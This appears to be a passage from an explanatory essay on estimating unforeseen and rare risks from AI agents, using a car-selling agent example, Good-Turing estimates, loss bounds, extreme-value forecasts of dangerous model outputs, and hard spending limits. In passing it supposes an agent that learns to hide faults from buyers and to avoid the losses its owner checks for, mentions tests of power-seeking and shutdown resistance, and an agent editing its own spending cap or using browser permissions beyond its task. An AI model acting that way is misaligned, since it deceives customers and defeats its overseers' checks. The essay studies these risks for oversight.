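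*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI research mostly ignores uncertainty about possibilities nobody has listed. Reinforcement learning typically assumes that an agent will work in the same environment it trained in. Methods that represent uncertainty usually need someone to define the possible hypotheses first. Training hard on listed risks may even make an agent worse at handling others, because it learns to rely on the list. The paper compares this to the 2007 mortgage crisis, when lenders relied on models that assumed many risky borrowers wouldn't default together.

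The economist Milton Friedman rejected the distinction and thought we could treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. This may be a reasonable way to model people's choices, but it doesn't help a forecaster with events that nobody has conceived of.

Lehman and colleagues suggest learning from evolution, which tries many different designs and keeps the ones that survive. One of their examples is the zebra mussel, which spread rapidly through the Great Lakes after arriving in ships from Europe. I find the example less impressive than they do, because we notice the species that thrive in a new place and not the ones that die there. Trying many designs also requires being able to withstand the failures, which a company with thousands of cars might manage but an owner with one car can't.

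### Estimating what hasn't happened yet

Forecasters can sometimes estimate how likely a new kind of event is without knowing what it will be. Suppose the owner of the invented car business goes through the 200 past jobs and gives each one a single label for its most serious side effect, or "none" if there wasn't one. Six kinds of side effect appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next job will have a label not yet on the list is then

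number of labels seen once / number of jobs = 6/200 = 3%

I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited the basic idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking codes during the war. To see why it works, remove one job from the record and ask whether its label appears among the other 199. For 194 jobs it does, and for six it doesn't. So 3% of the jobs would have been a surprise to somebody who had seen all the others. More formally, if label *k* has probability *p*ₖ and there are *N* jobs, then on average

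(number of labels seen once) / *N* = sum over *k* of *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)^(*N*−1)

The right side is the chance that a job has a label that didn't appear in *N* − 1 others.

At a 3% chance per job, the chance of at least one side effect of a new kind over the next 100 jobs is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. An owner who plans to keep using the agent should therefore expect a side effect that nobody has listed.

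The estimate is rough because six is a small number, and anything from about 1% to 6.5% would be plausible. It also depends on how finely the owner divides the labels. If "wrong phone number in the advert" and "wrong address in the advert" count as two kinds instead of one, more labels may appear only once. The 3% also doesn't measure how serious a new kind of consequence would be.

### Limiting what hasn't been seen

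The owner can deal with disasters separately by counting large losses instead of kinds of consequence. Suppose none of the 200 jobs cost the owner more than $5,000, whatever the cause. As with improper payments, if the jobs are independent, the 95% upper limit on *p*, the chance that a job loses more than that, is about 1.5%. This limit solves (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ = 5% and is roughly 3 divided by the number of jobs. It covers losses from causes nobody has listed, as long as the owner would have noticed the loss.

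However, 1.5% is not very reassuring if the business grows. The clean record is consistent with a rate that would produce 150 large losses in the next 10,000 jobs. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the owner would need about three million jobs without a large loss.

Developers of AI models have the same difficulty on a bigger scale, since they may test a model on a few thousand requests before it answers billions. A model's answers to the same request vary, so a request that produces a safe answer in one test may still have, say, a 0.1% chance of producing a dangerous one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) got more information out of each request by measuring this probability, and studied how the highest value grows with the number of requests.

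Let *p* be the highest probability we expect among *n* requests. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that for large *n*, −ln(−ln *p*) often rises linearly with ln *n*. The team fitted a line to the ten riskiest requests in a small test and extended it to larger *n*. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a probability of 0.1%, and the riskiest of 1,000 has 1%. Since 0.01 = 0.001^(2/3), each tenfold increase in requests raises the probability to the power 2/3. We should then expect about 4.6% for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and 13% for the riskiest of 100,000.

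The main experiments used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, which the team put to versions of Claude 3 and 3.5. When they forecast the riskiest of 90,000 requests from only 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, the comparison with a simpler method, which fits one standard curve to all the requests, looked like this:

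| What they forecast | Average error, new method | Average error, simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any request | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of requests above a set probability (from 1,000 requests) | Factor of 6 | Factor of 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one match with a set dangerous answer (from 1,000 requests) | Factor of 20 | Factor of 300 |

A factor of 50 is a large error, but many of these probabilities were tiny, and the average difference in the first row was under two percentage points. The new method's forecasts of the highest probability were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence. In a separate test, the team used multiple-choice questions to see whether a model would seek power or resist being switched off, and the forecasts were off by about five percentage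 points on average. A model may act differently as an agent than its answers to these questions suggest.

A later study, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), also reports close forecasts. It used 30% of a set of 7,725 requests to forecast the risk from the other 70%. But the set consisted of 309 requests with 25 paraphrases each. If paraphrases of the same request ended up in both parts, this was an easier test than forecasting the response to new requests.

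These methods deal with rare behaviour, which is different from behaviour nobody has thought of. Jones and colleagues had to decide what counted as a dangerous answer before they could measure its probability. The car owner's limit on large losses is much cruder, but it doesn't require anyone to guess how a loss will happen.

### When the record stops applying

The estimates of 3% and 1.5% both assume that the next job will be like the last 200. Suppose the agent can also make phone calls from job 201. Only jobs done with the phone are evidence about the risk it adds, as with a recently added payments account, so after ten of them without a large loss, the upper limit is still about 26%. The Good-Turing estimate fails in the same way, because the six one-off side effects all came from an agent without a phone.

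An agent that learns can invalidate the record without any new channel. Suppose that after job 150 the agent discovered that hiding faults raises the price and that buyers rarely complain in time. Only the last 50 jobs then show how it behaves now. If none of them caused a large loss, the upper limit on the chance of one is about 6% per job. That limit assumes the agent has stopped changing. If it has also learned which losses the owner checks for, a clean record may mean that it now causes losses of other kinds.

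People who interact with an agent can also adapt to it. Jones and colleagues assumed that later requests would come from the same source as the test requests, but they warn that attackers may adjust their requests to the model. They suggest continuing to measure the risk while people use the model, so that the forecast can be updated as the requests change.

The order of the jobs can give the car owner an early warning. If the six one-off side effects are spread evenly over the 200 jobs, 3% is a fair estimate. If all six happened in the last 50 jobs, those jobs alone would give an estimate of at least 6/50, or 12%, and the owner should find out what changed.

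### Limits that hold whatever the plan

Some limits hold whatever the agent has done before, and whether or not anyone has guessed its plan. If the payments account holds $300 and has no overdraft, the agent can't pay out more than $300 from it. Yampolskiy quotes a similar suggestion by Michael Nielsen that we can predict some things even about a world with far more intelligent AI by asking what the laws of physics exclude. For example, Mars is never less than about three light-minutes away, so nothing an agent on Earth does now can affect anything there within the next two minutes.

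A limit like this may let the owner see that the worst case is bearable without forecasting what will happen or how likely it is. An owner who can afford to lose $300 doesn't need to know all the ways the agent could waste it.

The $300 balance limits what the agent can pay from that account, but not what it can promise by email, and a promise to pay for a buyer's future repairs could cost far more than $300. The limit also rises to $8,300 if the buyer pays $8,000 into the same account. The owner can avoid this by having the money go to an account that the agent can't use.

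A limit is also stronger when it is enforced by something outside the agent's control, such as a bank that refuses to pay more than the balance. A spending cap in a settings file is weaker, because an agent that can edit files on the same machine may be able to change it. OpenAI's agent similarly used its browser's permissions to change the time on a post.

Unlike a past record, a limit that the agent can't change still holds when the agent learns something new, but a new channel can provide a way around it. If the owner adds a credit card with $5,000 of credit, the most the agent can spend rises immediately from $300 to $5,300, even though its clean record of 200 jobs hasn't changed.
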